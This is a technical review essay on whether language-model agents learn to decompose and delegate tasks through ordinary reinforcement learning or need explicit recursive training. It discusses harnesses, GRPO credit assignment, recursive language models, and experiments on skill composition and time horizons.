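# Whether Language Models Learn to Decompose Tasks Without Explicit Recursive Training

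## Decomposition, delegation and recursion

Task decomposition is the replacement of a task by smaller subtasks whose results together solve it. Since at least 2021, researchers have tried to get large language models, which are neural networks that read text and continue it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, to work this way. By 2026, such models can use tools to complete jobs of hundreds or thousands of steps, which suggests that they have learned to break up the work. It is much less clear whether they learned this from ordinary training, and whether it helps to train a model specifically to hand parts of a task to copies of itself.

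### The agent and its training

A language model only writes text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a program called the harness (some papers say "scaffold"), and the two run in a loop. Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* sets out this loop in a dozen or so lines of code. The harness gives the model a list of tools, such as web search, file reading or a code interpreter. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The harness carries out the request and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop stops when the model writes an answer with no request in it. The record of the whole loop is called a trajectory. In the training of Kimi K3, a model from July 2026, one trajectory can contain thousands of requests. A flat agent is a single model instance that works through a task in one trajectory,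 with tools but without help from other instances.

Everything the model reads and writes in one call has to fit in its context window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) puts GPT-5's window at 272,000 tokens, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) puts the first Harry Potter novel at about 100,000. When a trajectory outgrows the window, the harness usually applies compaction, replacing the older part of the text with a summary.

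Developers have two main ways to train an agent. In supervised fine-tuning they collect example trajectories and adjust the model's weights until it tends to reproduce them. (They leave the tool outputs out of the calculation, since the model should learn to write requests and has no need to predict what a search engine returns.) Reinforcement learning needs no examples to copy. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the update makes the better ones more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final result is right. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and gives attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, the advantage

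$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. The update then raises or lowers the probability of every token in attempt $i$ according to that one number.

If an agent splits a job sensibly but gets the final addition wrong, an update based on a single outcome reward makes the sensible split less likely along with the error. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, call this reward lossy because the optimizer has to infer from it which skill decided the outcome. Lambert estimates that one such reward has to cover 100,000 to a million tokens of text. Terzolo and colleagues instead divided the reward among subtasks before the update, which decomposes the reward rather than the task. They gained 11.5 points on ScienceWorld and 9.8 on FrozenLake, two benchmarks whose tasks mix very different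 skills, but nothing beyond noise on HotpotQA and DeepResearch, where the skills differ less. A plain outcome reward can still teach splitting, but only if attempts that split well succeed more often, over many attempts, than those that don't.

### Five things called decomposition

Suppose a file holds 40,000 text messages of about 30 tokens each, and a user wants to know how many are spam. The file is 1.2 million tokens long, and GPT-5 could hold less than a quarter of it at once. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models on smaller versions of this type of question, where each item is easy to label alone but the answer depends on nearly all of them. A total that is off by $n$ earns $0.75^n$ of a point, so one that is off by five earns about 0.24.

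The most familiar form of decomposition is a set of subgoals inside a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Here, the model would label each message and then count the labels. The labels and messages have to share one context window, and this file is too large for that window, so the model cannot start. The method also fails on files that do fit. Bertsch and colleagues examined 2,400 reasoning traces from the model DeepSeek-R1 on their synthetic questions. They found that 56.3% contained no answer and 75.7% broke off in mid-sentence, and the model scored below the random baseline. They think it ran out of tokens because it was labelling every item first, which is a reasonable way to split the task but needs more tokens than the model had.

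A flat agent can also follow a plan. The harness keeps the messages in a file, and the agent writes down its steps: read messages 1 to 2,000, label them, note the count, and move on to the next batch, for twenty rounds in all. Each round adds 60,000 tokens of messages, so the window is nearly full after four rounds and needs compaction. This can work for a count, because the summary only has to preserve the running total and the place in the file. It would work less well for a question that compares early messages with late ones. Zhang and colleagues object to compaction because it relies on early details being safe to forget.

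Delegation means handing a subtask to another model call, which works in its own context and returns a result. The instance that receives the subtask is a subagent, and the instance that splits the task, starts the subagents and combines their results is the orchestrator. An orchestrator that delegates in words writes out each subtask, for instance "count the spam in messages 1 to 500 and return a number". Eighty requests of perhaps 40 tokens each cover the file, and the orchestrator's own context window holds only the requests and the eighty numbers. This becomes impractical when the subtasks are small, because one request per message would take 1.6 million tokens to write, more than the file itself contains.

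Delegation by code removes that limit. The orchestrator writes a short program that loops over the input and calls a model on each slice:

```
total = 0
for i in range(0, len(messages), 200):
    batch = messages[i:i+200]
    total += int(ask_model("How many are spam? Reply with a number.", batch))
```

This makes 200 calls, each with about 6,000 tokens of messages, and the program would be the same length for a file a thousand times larger. Python does the adding, so any error in the total comes from the labels. The Recursive Language Model (RLM), a harness by Zhang and colleagues, works this way. It stores the prompt as a variable in a code environment, where code can call the model on parts of the prompt.

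In the delegation described so far, subagents could not start subagents of their own. Recursion depth is the number of levels of model calls below the root, so that arrangement has depth 1, and nested delegation has depth above 1. Sandlund uses a harness with only two tools, one that reads a slice of the document and one that starts a fresh copy of the model on a subtask, and gives each copy a window of 8,000 tokens. For order-independent tasks, his agents halve their range and delegate the halves until a piece is small enough to read. Eight halvings would reduce the spam file to pieces of under 5,000 tokens. For tasks where order matters, each agent reads the next slice, updates a running result and hands the rest of the document to one successor. The spam file would then need a chain more than 150 levels deep.

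Depth is a poor measure of how sophisticated a decomposition is. The spam count needs no nesting once a loop is available. Nesting becomes useful when the harness doesn't provide a loop, or when a subtask unpredictably turns out to be too big as well. The word "recursive" is also used more loosely in this literature than in programming. By default, the RLM runs at depth 1, which means the model it calls cannot make further calls.

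### History, 2021 to 2024

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) is an early case of recursion with trained language models. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, which had a context window of 2,048 tokens, to summarize whole novels. A fixed algorithm split each book into chunks. The model summarized each chunk, then summarized the joined summaries, and so on up a tree, which reached depth 3 for books of hundreds of thousands of words. Recursion was meant to make oversight easier, since people could judge a summary of summaries without reading the book. Collecting the data without recursion would have cost over 50 times as much per example. The model's summaries matched human quality for about 5% of the books. Wu and colleagues say a model might learn both to break a task into simpler ones and to respond once those have answers. They trained the model only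 to respond, because chunking a book takes no learning.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to get a model to decompose tasks without training it to do so. A few worked examples lead the model to list easier subproblems, and further prompts have it solve them in order, with the earlier answers included. When asked to join the last letters of twelve words, a GPT-3 model reached 74.0% accuracy with this method, compared with 31.8% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. On SCAN, which translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into action sequences, it reached 99.7% on the commands with the longest action sequences, compared with 16.2% with chain of thought.

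Least-to-most prompting fixes the list of subproblems before the model attempts any of them. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller et al., 2023) splits a task only after an attempt at it fails. A controller program gives the whole task to an executor, a model that acts step by step. If the executor reports failure, a planner breaks the task into steps, typically three to five, and the controller repeats the procedure on each step up to a maximum depth. On TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from other crafted items, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 52% of tasks with this method, compared with 27% when it planned once at the start and 19% when it acted step by step without a planner.

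In *THREAD*, Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues (2024) let the model choose when to delegate by writing a certain marker in its output. The harness then starts a child instance with the parent's last line as its context, and the child returns only what it prints at the end. GPT-3.5 reached 93.5% on TextCraft, but the prompt contained examples of successful spawning at different depths, and much of the skill seems to have come from those examples. On the household game ALFWorld, Schroeder and colleagues also tried replacing the separate examples for each task type with one general set. GPT-3.5 stayed at 95.5%, while the small model CodeLlama-7b fell from 91.0% to 61.9%.

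### Two claims

In all four of these systems, people specified how to split tasks, either in a program or in worked examples. The current claims are about training. Claim A is that ordinary reinforcement learning on tool use, without any training on delegation, already teaches models to decompose tasks. Claim B is that explicit recursive training, or recursion built into the model's architecture, adds capability beyond that. In explicit recursive training, the model can call copies of itself, and its weights are updated according to how it does so.

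Sandlund holds that models have only a weak prior for splitting up a long document, because pre-training is plain continuation of text and the later training on agent tasks does not teach strategies for dividing a context. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Agent Optimization* that developers should train a model for the recursion they intend to run. They point out that most existing systems add recursion to a model that never learned when to delegate, how to word a subtask, or how to combine the results.

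It is easy to treat evidence for A as evidence against B, but they involve different comparisons. Write $S(m,h)$ for the score of model $m$ in harness $h$. Let $m_0$ be a model before reinforcement learning on tools, $m_1$ the same model after it, and $m_2$ the model after explicit recursive training on top. Let $h_f$ be a flat harness and $h_d$ one that allows delegation. A implies roughly that

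$$S(m_1, h_d) > S(m_0, h_d),$$

with trajectories that show sensible splitting as the reason. B says that

$$S(m_2, h_d) > \max\{S(m_1, h_d),\, S(m_1, h_f)\}$$

on a comparable budget of tokens. Both inequalities can hold together, if ordinary training gets a model part of the way. Both can fail as well.

One result from Zhang and colleagues is consistent with both A and B. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems made of interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% on its own, 50.6% in the RLM harness, and 65.6% in the same harness when the prompt also gave hints on how to decompose. The gain without hints fits A, although in the mathematics portion the harness without hints cut the score from 26.0% to 5.6%. The further gain with hints means that the model's own decompositions could be improved, and recursive training would have to improve them to have an advantage. This is not direct evidence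 for B, because the improvement came from hints rather than training. Nor is it clean evidence for A, because outsiders do not know what GPT-5.2's training contained and can only assume that a recent commercial model had "ordinary training". Sandlund notes that Kimi K2.5's developers trained it by reinforcement learning to call subagents, and that OpenAI has trained multi-agent behavior too.

### What would show that a model has learned to decompose

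The clearest sign that a model has learned to decompose tasks is that it splits one without being told to. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review sets of files, with prompts that neither required nor forbade subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5 in 44 and GLM-5.3 in 74. Claude Opus 5 apparently does not delegate unless asked. The files fit in every model's context window, so lack of room did not force the models to delegate. However, the models ran in commercial harnesses with their own instructions and a ready-made tool for starting subagents, which may have encouraged delegation even though the user's prompt did not ask for it.

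Delegating often is also different from delegating well. *DecisionBench* (2026), a benchmark of delegation among different models, scores the two separately. It reports that an orchestrator's first choice was the right model 14.2% of the time when it had no information about the other models, and 29.5% of the time when it could look them up.

Each subtask should be well specified and smaller than the original task. An orchestrator that passes the whole question on unchanged is delegating without decomposing, as Sandlund sometimes saw GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and the untrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B do in his two-tool harness. The subagent then faces the same 1.2 million tokens with the same context window, so it can offer at most a second attempt. This failure can't be identified from the subtask's wording alone, because "How many messages are spam?" is a good subtask if the subagent receives only half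 the file.

Other questions need subtasks that look unlike the original. One of Sandlund's training questions asks in how many sections the sentences with a proper noun outnumber the sentences without one. An agent that sees only part of a section cannot answer that for its part; it has to return both tallies for every section it touches, and the orchestrator has to have told it so. An orchestrator that merely repeats the question over slices would pass the spam test and fail this one. Even the spam test needs a rule for messages that straddle a cut, or two agents will count them twice. (Sandlund's rule is that an agent owns whatever begins in its range.)

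A model that has learned to decompose tasks should also avoid splitting a task when that does not help. In Sandlund's harness, Claude Opus 4.6 was better than the other models at assigning ranges of the document to subagents, but it built such large trees of subagents that a 100-question test used up $300, and then it overcounted. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its trajectories and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about an eighth. Fable 5's score differed by less than a point between the harness in which the benchmark counted delegation and a second harness, and the only model with a statistically significant gain, Grok 4.5, delegated less than Fable 5. *APEX-Accounting* attributes heavy delegation to model preference, which is plausible, though the two harnesses may well differ in other ways.

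An agent might answer the spam question with one regular expression, a search pattern that counts, for example, messages containing "winner" or a web link. This is not decomposition, because no model labels the messages. Whether it is a failure depends on the file. If each message carries a tag with its category, the pattern can be exact and subagents are unnecessary, so the model has chosen well. If identifying spam requires understanding the messages, the pattern only gives a guess. Zhang and colleagues saw models fall back on keyword heuristics when they removed the sub-calls, and Gandhi and colleagues expect the same of a single agent with a 32,000-token window and transcripts of at least 55,000 tokens. The trajectory looks the same whether the pattern is exact or a guess. Rewriting the spam to remove the telltale words and checking whether the count stays the same would distinguish the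 two cases.

The orchestrator must then combine the results correctly, and current models seem to be weakest at this step. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task and used a language model to grade how well each one decomposed, delegated and aggregated. Aggregation consistently scored lowest. The harness barred the orchestrator from using tools or answering by itself, so the grades measure how well a model splits a task but not whether it would choose to split it. A wrong total can also come from the subagents' errors rather than from bad aggregation. Suppose 4,000 of the 40,000 messages are spam and the subagents mislabel 1% of each kind. They miss 40 spam messages and add 360 harmless ones, so a faultless orchestrator reports 4,320, and an experimenter who sees only that total could wrongly blame the orchestrator.

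Finally, the skill should carry over to a harness the model did not use in training. Lambert cites an NVIDIA experiment on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repairs, in which the same model scored 3.8% in the Codex harness and 34.6% in Qwen Code. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks with the same algorithm then added 22.6 points in Codex, which the model had used poorly, and 0.6 in Qwen Code, which it already used well. A gain from recursive training could likewise come mostly from learning how one particular spawning tool works, rather than how to divide a problem. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to test the trained model in a second harness, preferably one that calls subagents differently.

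## What ordinary reinforcement learning teaches about splitting tasks

The argument for claim A is that an outcome reward makes the habits of successful attempts more likely. Splitting a task can be one of those habits, so a model can learn to do it without being rewarded for splitting itself.

This works only if splitting raises the success rate on the training tasks and the model sometimes splits tasks before training starts. The second condition is necessary because the update only reweights attempts that the model makes. Claim A also requires that a model that learns to set subgoals inside its own context can apply that skill to writing subtasks for another instance. The experiments below mostly test the first two conditions and don't settle whether the skill transfers.

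### How an outcome reward can favor splitting

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Three attempts split the task, and two of those succeed. The other seven try to solve it directly, and one succeeds. The mean reward is 0.3, so under GRPO each success has an advantage of 0.7 and each failure has an advantage of −0.3. The total advantage is 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1 for the splitting attempts and 0.7 − 6 × 0.3 = −1.1 for the direct ones. The update therefore moves probability from direct attempts to splitting ones, even though it also makes the one failed split less likely.

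More generally, let $p$ be the share of attempts that split, $q_s$ the success rate of those attempts and $q_d$ the success rate of direct ones. In a group of $G$ attempts, the advantages of the splitting attempts add up on average to

$$(G-1)\,p\,(1-p)\,(q_s-q_d).$$

The last factor determines whether training encourages or discourages splitting. If splitting causes more errors than it prevents, as it may on easy tasks, the same training removes it. The factor $p$ makes the sum small when the model rarely splits. The table below assumes $q_s = 0.6$, $q_d = 0.2$ and groups of ten. Its last column treats the tendency to split as a single number, the log-odds of $p$, which each update shifts in proportion to the sum above.

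| Initial rate of splitting | Groups with at least one split | Average sum of advantages | Updates to reach 50%, relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 0.76 | 1 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.036 | about 30 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.00036 | about 2,800 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because no single parameter in a neural network controls splitting, and training on related habits can also change how often the model splits. But training runs are finite, so a sufficiently rare behavior may never appear in one. On FrozenLake, Terzolo and colleagues ran 312 updates on batches of 64 tasks, or about 20,000 groups. With ten attempts per group, a model that split once in 10,000 attempts would have produced about 20 splits over the run, 12 of them successful at the assumed rate. A model that split once in a million attempts would most likely have produced none.

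The problem is worse when direct attempts cannot succeed at all, as with a file too long for the context window. If no attempt in a group splits the task successfully, every attempt scores zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. An outcome reward therefore helps least on the tasks that most need decomposition, unless the developers add easier versions to the training set or first fine-tune the model on a few examples.

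### Subgoals in chains of thought

The starting rate also matters in practice. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, by identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did poorly at first. After 250 updates, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

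A classifier built on GPT-4o-mini searched the models' reasoning for four behaviors: verification (checking an intermediate result), backtracking (abandoning a failing approach), subgoal setting (proposing an intermediate step to aim for), and backward chaining (working from the target towards the inputs). Before training, Qwen showed all four substantially more often than Llama. Qwen's accuracy jumped around update 30, at the same time as verification and backtracking became more frequent.

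Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so this comparison alone proves little. Gandhi and colleagues therefore taught Llama the behaviors by fine-tuning it on Countdown reasoning written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same reinforcement learning then brought it level with Qwen or above it. Fine-tuning on reasoning that showed the behaviors but reached wrong answers worked equally well. Fine-tuning on an empty chain of thought, or on one padded to the same length with placeholder tokens, left Llama at roughly 30–35%, so the extra tokens did not cause the improvement. In a less targeted experiment, they continued Llama's pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text selected for these behaviors. Llama again improved about as much as Qwen, while text selected for the absence of the behaviors gave only a limited gain. For small models and one puzzle, this is good evidence that reinforcement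 learning needs a model that already shows some of these behaviors.

The result for subgoals supports claim A less. When the fine-tuning had supplied all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. Subgoal setting persisted when the fine-tuning had paired it with backtracking alone. Countdown puzzles have few numbers and each guess is quick to check, so trying combinations and abandoning the bad ones probably uses tokens better than naming intermediate targets. An outcome reward favors whichever of the model's habits work best, and here decomposition wasn't among them. Gandhi and colleagues expect the balance of behaviors to depend heavily on the task.

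Some of the decline could also reflect a change in wording. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried solutions until one fit. It was still checking its work, but a classifier that looks for explicit checks would find fewer of them. A model might likewise keep working through subgoals after it stops stating them.

Later papers reuse these categories but count them differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each behavior at most once per response, so a response with one subgoal counts the same as a response with ten. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) tracks each behavior as a share of all behaviors while reinforcement learning shortens a model's reasoning. If only backtracking increases, the share for subgoals falls even though the model sets as many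 as before.

### Creation or amplification

Reinforcement learning may not teach a model anything new if it only reweights what the model already does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this case in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or 92%, chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% success rate on each of two problems, and training raises one rate to 80% and drops the other to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 1% to 40%, while pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

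Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in multiple model families and in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead at $k = 1$, but the base models passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

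Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, since a wrong derivation sometimes ends in the right number. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved at all. On the school-mathematics set GSM8K, there were 25 of these for the base model, and 24 had at least one sound derivation. The code results, where an answer must pass unit tests, showed the same pattern. Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, did raise the whole curve, including the part at large $k$.

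This result is compatible with claim A. Someone who runs an agent once cares about the first attempt, so a model that splits a task sensibly 80% of the time instead of 1% has, for practical purposes, learned to decompose it. The result does count against the more ambitious hope that ordinary training will lead a model to forms of decomposition it never produced before. Yue and colleagues suggest that interaction with an environment over many turns might lift this limit by giving the model new kinds of experience, but their own experiments did not include such interaction.

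### New combinations of old skills

Decomposition mostly involves combining skills that a model already has, so the most relevant studies test whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented string functions with uninformative names such as `func_16` and taught a model to predict the output of each one. They then hid the definitions and asked for the output of nested calls. Reinforcement learning taught the model to nest functions when it trained on pairs but not when it trained on single functions, and the skill carried over to deeper nesting than it had seen in training. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the same kind of problem had no such effect.

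The trained model's lead in pass@k also depends on how deeply the functions are nested. With one function, and to a lesser extent with two, the base model closed the gap as $k$ grew, much as Yue and colleagues had found. With three or more, the trained model kept a large lead even at high $k$, according to *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). Yuan and colleagues argue that the earlier negative results came from tasks the base model could already do fairly well, where many attempts will turn up an answer. They also report that training on nested strings improved a model's Countdown play, provided it had already learned the game's basic arithmetic skills.

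*Composition-RL* (2026) uses ordinary problems with checkable answers instead of toy string tasks. It trains models on pairs of problems, linked so that the answer to the first is an input to the second. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the separate problems. The gain was smaller for a model with 14 billion parameters, which scored 80.4% compared with 70.1%. This may work partly because a correct final answer usually requires a correct intermediate answer, so rewarding only the final answer also indirectly checks the intermediate one.

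If the training tasks never require combining skills, the benefit mostly disappears. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills in isolation, then tested them on problems that needed both. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the isolated skills, raising accuracy on polygon rotation by nearly 70 points from a base of 13%. Accuracy on the combined problems improved much less, and only where the two skills were closely related. Claim A therefore depends heavily on what is in the training set. A model trained on thousands of short questions might never learn to split a long one, whereas software repair and web research almost always involve tasks with parts.

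*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined which combinations a model learns by representing each Countdown solution as a tree, in which every branch is a smaller calculation that the model could reuse. After reinforcement learning, the model solved puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on and used tree shapes it had not seen in training. It mastered shallow trees that divide the work evenly before deep, lopsided ones. At equal depth, its performance remained fragile on trees that lean to the right, such as $a - (b \times (c + d))$. These may be hard because a model writing the expression from left to right has to commit to the subtraction before working out the number to subtract. If so, planning may be hard for a similar reason, since an orchestrator also has to specify its subtasks before it has any of their results.

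Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about combination. They taught Qwen-2.5-1.5B an unfamiliar arithmetic in which the numbers 0 to 10 have scrambled names. In some problems the model applies a series of operations to a known number, and in others it recovers an unknown number from the result. It can work forward through the operations, which suits the first kind of problem, or backward by undoing them, which suits the second. They trained one version of the model on only forward solutions, another on only backward ones and a third on a random mixture. They then trained all three on longer problems with reinforcement learning.

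The version trained on the mixture rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, mainly because it learned, in only about 40 updates, which method fits which problem. The forward-only version scored 10.7% on the longer recovery problems before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after. Working backward would have solved them, but the model never found that method. The forward-only result is an experimental example of the near-zero row in the table.

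Krishnamurthy and colleagues then linked several problems into chains. If the fine-tuning data included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could already solve the individual problems. They acknowledge that this finding is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

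Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained on chains of three to five, which made the first step harder. A model that handles each part of a chain correctly 30% of the time would solve 9% of chains of two but only 0.8% of chains of four. About 53% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success on the chains of two, compared with 6% on the chains of four. The same algorithm could therefore learn quickly from one training set and stall on the other. This explanation is a guess, since the models and tasks also differ, but training the unseeded model on chains of two would test it.

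Another positive result fits the pessimistic view fairly well. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method finds problems near the edge of what the model can do, adds teacher guidance on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the teacher introduced. The new patterns come at least partly from the teacher, so the method is closer to distillation than to the model discovering the patterns itself.

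Part of the dispute over whether training creates new abilities comes from measuring ability on whole tasks or on single choices. If a task needs 20 good choices in a row and a base model makes each one correctly half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is about 0.02%. If training raises each choice to 95%, the success rate on a single attempt becomes 36%. This looks like a new ability when measured on the whole task, even though training only made existing behavior more common at each choice. Long agent tasks are much more like this example than like a competition problem, so amplifying existing behavior may be enough for claim A to hold, as long as the model can already make each kind of split.

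### How much a prompt recovers

If the ability to split a task is already latent in a model, an instruction should bring out much of it without any training. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (a different Zhang from the one behind the RLM), tested this on factual recall. One of their benchmarks, MedConceptsQA, tests knowledge of what medical codes mean. A model can try to recall code 57.95 directly, or it can divide that hard lookup into easier ones by recalling the chapter, then the range of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure. Models released as reasoning models tend to work through these steps unprompted, while their instruction-tuned counterparts often guess.

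When asked for the answer alone, the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%. A prompt telling both models to go through the hierarchy raised DeepSeek-V3 to 71.7% but DeepSeek-R1 only to 79.2%, which cut the gap by about two thirds, from 23.7 points to 7.5. Prompting closed the whole gap for DeepSeek-V3.1 and about half of it for Qwen2.5-32B on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known entities. Zhang and colleagues point out that these are released models whose training differed in more than reinforcement learning, so the gaps cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

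In a controlled experiment, they also trained Qwen3-8B on rare facts it didn't know, then tested it on common facts of other kinds that it had probably seen in pre-training but had failed to recall in three tries. Reinforcement learning raised recall of the common facts from 0% to 10.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 0.96%, so exposure to the training facts was not enough to produce the larger gain.

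Most of the gain came from repeatedly collecting new attempts as the model changed. Zhang and colleagues sampled attempts once from the original model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them, which gave 2.4%. Repeating the cycle with fresh attempts gave 9.6%, close to the result of full reinforcement learning. The policy-gradient argument would predict this, because each round raises the rate of the useful behavior and so gives the next round more successes to learn from. The pattern may not hold for every skill, since Yuan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers did not teach it to nest functions.

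Finding a medical code takes only a few small lookups, which is far simpler than dividing up a week of work. Still, if adding one sentence to the prompt recovers two thirds of the advantage gained from training, then much of what training adds is that the model uses a helpful approach without being asked. This is useful in an agent because users rarely know how a task should be divided.

### Splitting the credit

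None of the experiments so far gave the model tools or an environment to act in, but Terzolo and colleagues did. Their method divides the reward among subtasks but leaves the agent itself flat. They write a fixed list of subtasks for each environment. For ScienceWorld, a text game in which the agent carries out simple science experiments, the list has six entries, including breaking the experiment into subgoals, finding the right objects and reasoning about the results.

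After each attempt, the model that made it grades its own work on every subtask from 1 to 5, and names the turn that decided each grade. If attempt $i$ has reward $R_i$ and grade $g_{i,k}$ on subtask $k$, then that subtask's share of the reward is

$$r_{i,k} = R_i\,\frac{g_{i,k}-1}{\sum_j (g_{i,j}-1)}.$$

The shares always add up to $R_i$, so the model cannot raise its reward by giving itself high grades. Its advantage on subtask $k$ is its share for $k$ minus the group's average share for $k$.

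Two attempts can both earn 0.4 with opposite strengths. The first gathers the objects badly (grade 2) but interprets its results well (grade 4), and the second does the reverse. If they are the only two in the group, ordinary GRPO gives both an advantage of zero, so neither contributes to learning. The method above gives the first attempt shares of 0.1 for gathering and 0.3 for interpretation, and the second 0.3 and 0.1. The average share is 0.2 for each subtask, so each attempt has an advantage of +0.1 on the subtask it did well and −0.1 on the one it did badly. With equal weights, these advantages add up to zero. The method therefore concentrates each subtask's advantage on the tokens near the turn that decided it, which makes good gathering more likely even when the attempt ended in a bad interpretation.

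The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The 11.5-point gain on ScienceWorld was a relative improvement of 26.7%, which implies a score of about 43 with ordinary GRPO. The 9.8-point gain on FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid with holes, was a relative improvement of 11.7% over a GRPO score of about 84. The gains were 1.9% on HotpotQA, which asks questions that need several searches, and 0.7% on the DeepResearch task. Both were well within the margin of error, though the margin for HotpotQA was ±5.1%, so a modest benefit remains possible there.

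These gains come from the full method, not the split reward alone. The method also has the model reflect on its failures, retry from the turn where it went wrong, and learn from the successful retries by supervised fine-tuning. The headline figures compare this method with plain GRPO. Isolating the effect of the split would require a comparison with a version that retries but uses ordinary advantages. The figures also compare runs with equal numbers of updates. On FrozenLake, an update took about 2.4 times as long with the new method, so plain GRPO could have trained for more than twice as many steps in the same time. The ScienceWorld result is more convincing because the new method was 11% faster per update there, as retries repeat only the end of a long trajectory. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test tasks but not for variation between training runs.

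The difference between the benchmarks bears on claim A. HotpotQA allows at most five turns, and one of its graded subtasks is turning the question into focused queries instead of passing it on verbatim. Extra information about that subtask made no measurable difference, so agents may already learn as much query planning as these short tasks need from a plain outcome reward. In ScienceWorld, which allows 30 turns, agents trained with the plain reward still had a good deal left to learn.

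The missing skill was not necessarily decomposition. The grade for setting subgoals was usually decided around turn 2, while the grades for ordering actions and scientific reasoning were decided around turns 11 to 13. Terzolo and colleagues report that by roughly update 200 the model had learned how to handle the environment, and scientific reasoning had become the more important subtask. These results come from a small model that grades itself against a list written by people, so they are a rough guide at best. They suggest that an agent can have a reasonable plan early and still lose most of its reward later.

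### What longer time horizons can show

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Horizons have grown from minutes in 2023 to many hours in 2026. This growth can be read as evidence for claim A, because a job that takes a person all day has parts, and a model that finishes it has handled those parts in a workable order.

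But the horizon depends only on which tasks the model completes, and other improvements could lengthen it as well. Suppose a task consists of $n$ steps in a row, each of which succeeds independently with probability $r$. The model finishes half of its attempts when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln r}.$$

At $r = 0.99$ this is about 69 steps, and at $r = 0.999$ about 693. A model that makes errors a tenth as often has a horizon about ten times as long, even if it divides the work exactly as before. Real agents can also notice and undo their mistakes, so better backtracking would lengthen the horizon further. Backtracking is one of the behaviors that reinforcement learning strengthened on Countdown, while the use of subgoals declined. Larger context windows and better compaction would also lengthen the horizon.

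How long a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to its structure. Renaming variables across a codebase and designing a new component might each take a day, but only the design work needs much thought about where to divide it. If time horizons grew because models got better at decomposing tasks, the gains should be largest on tasks with many interdependent parts and smaller on long runs of similar steps.

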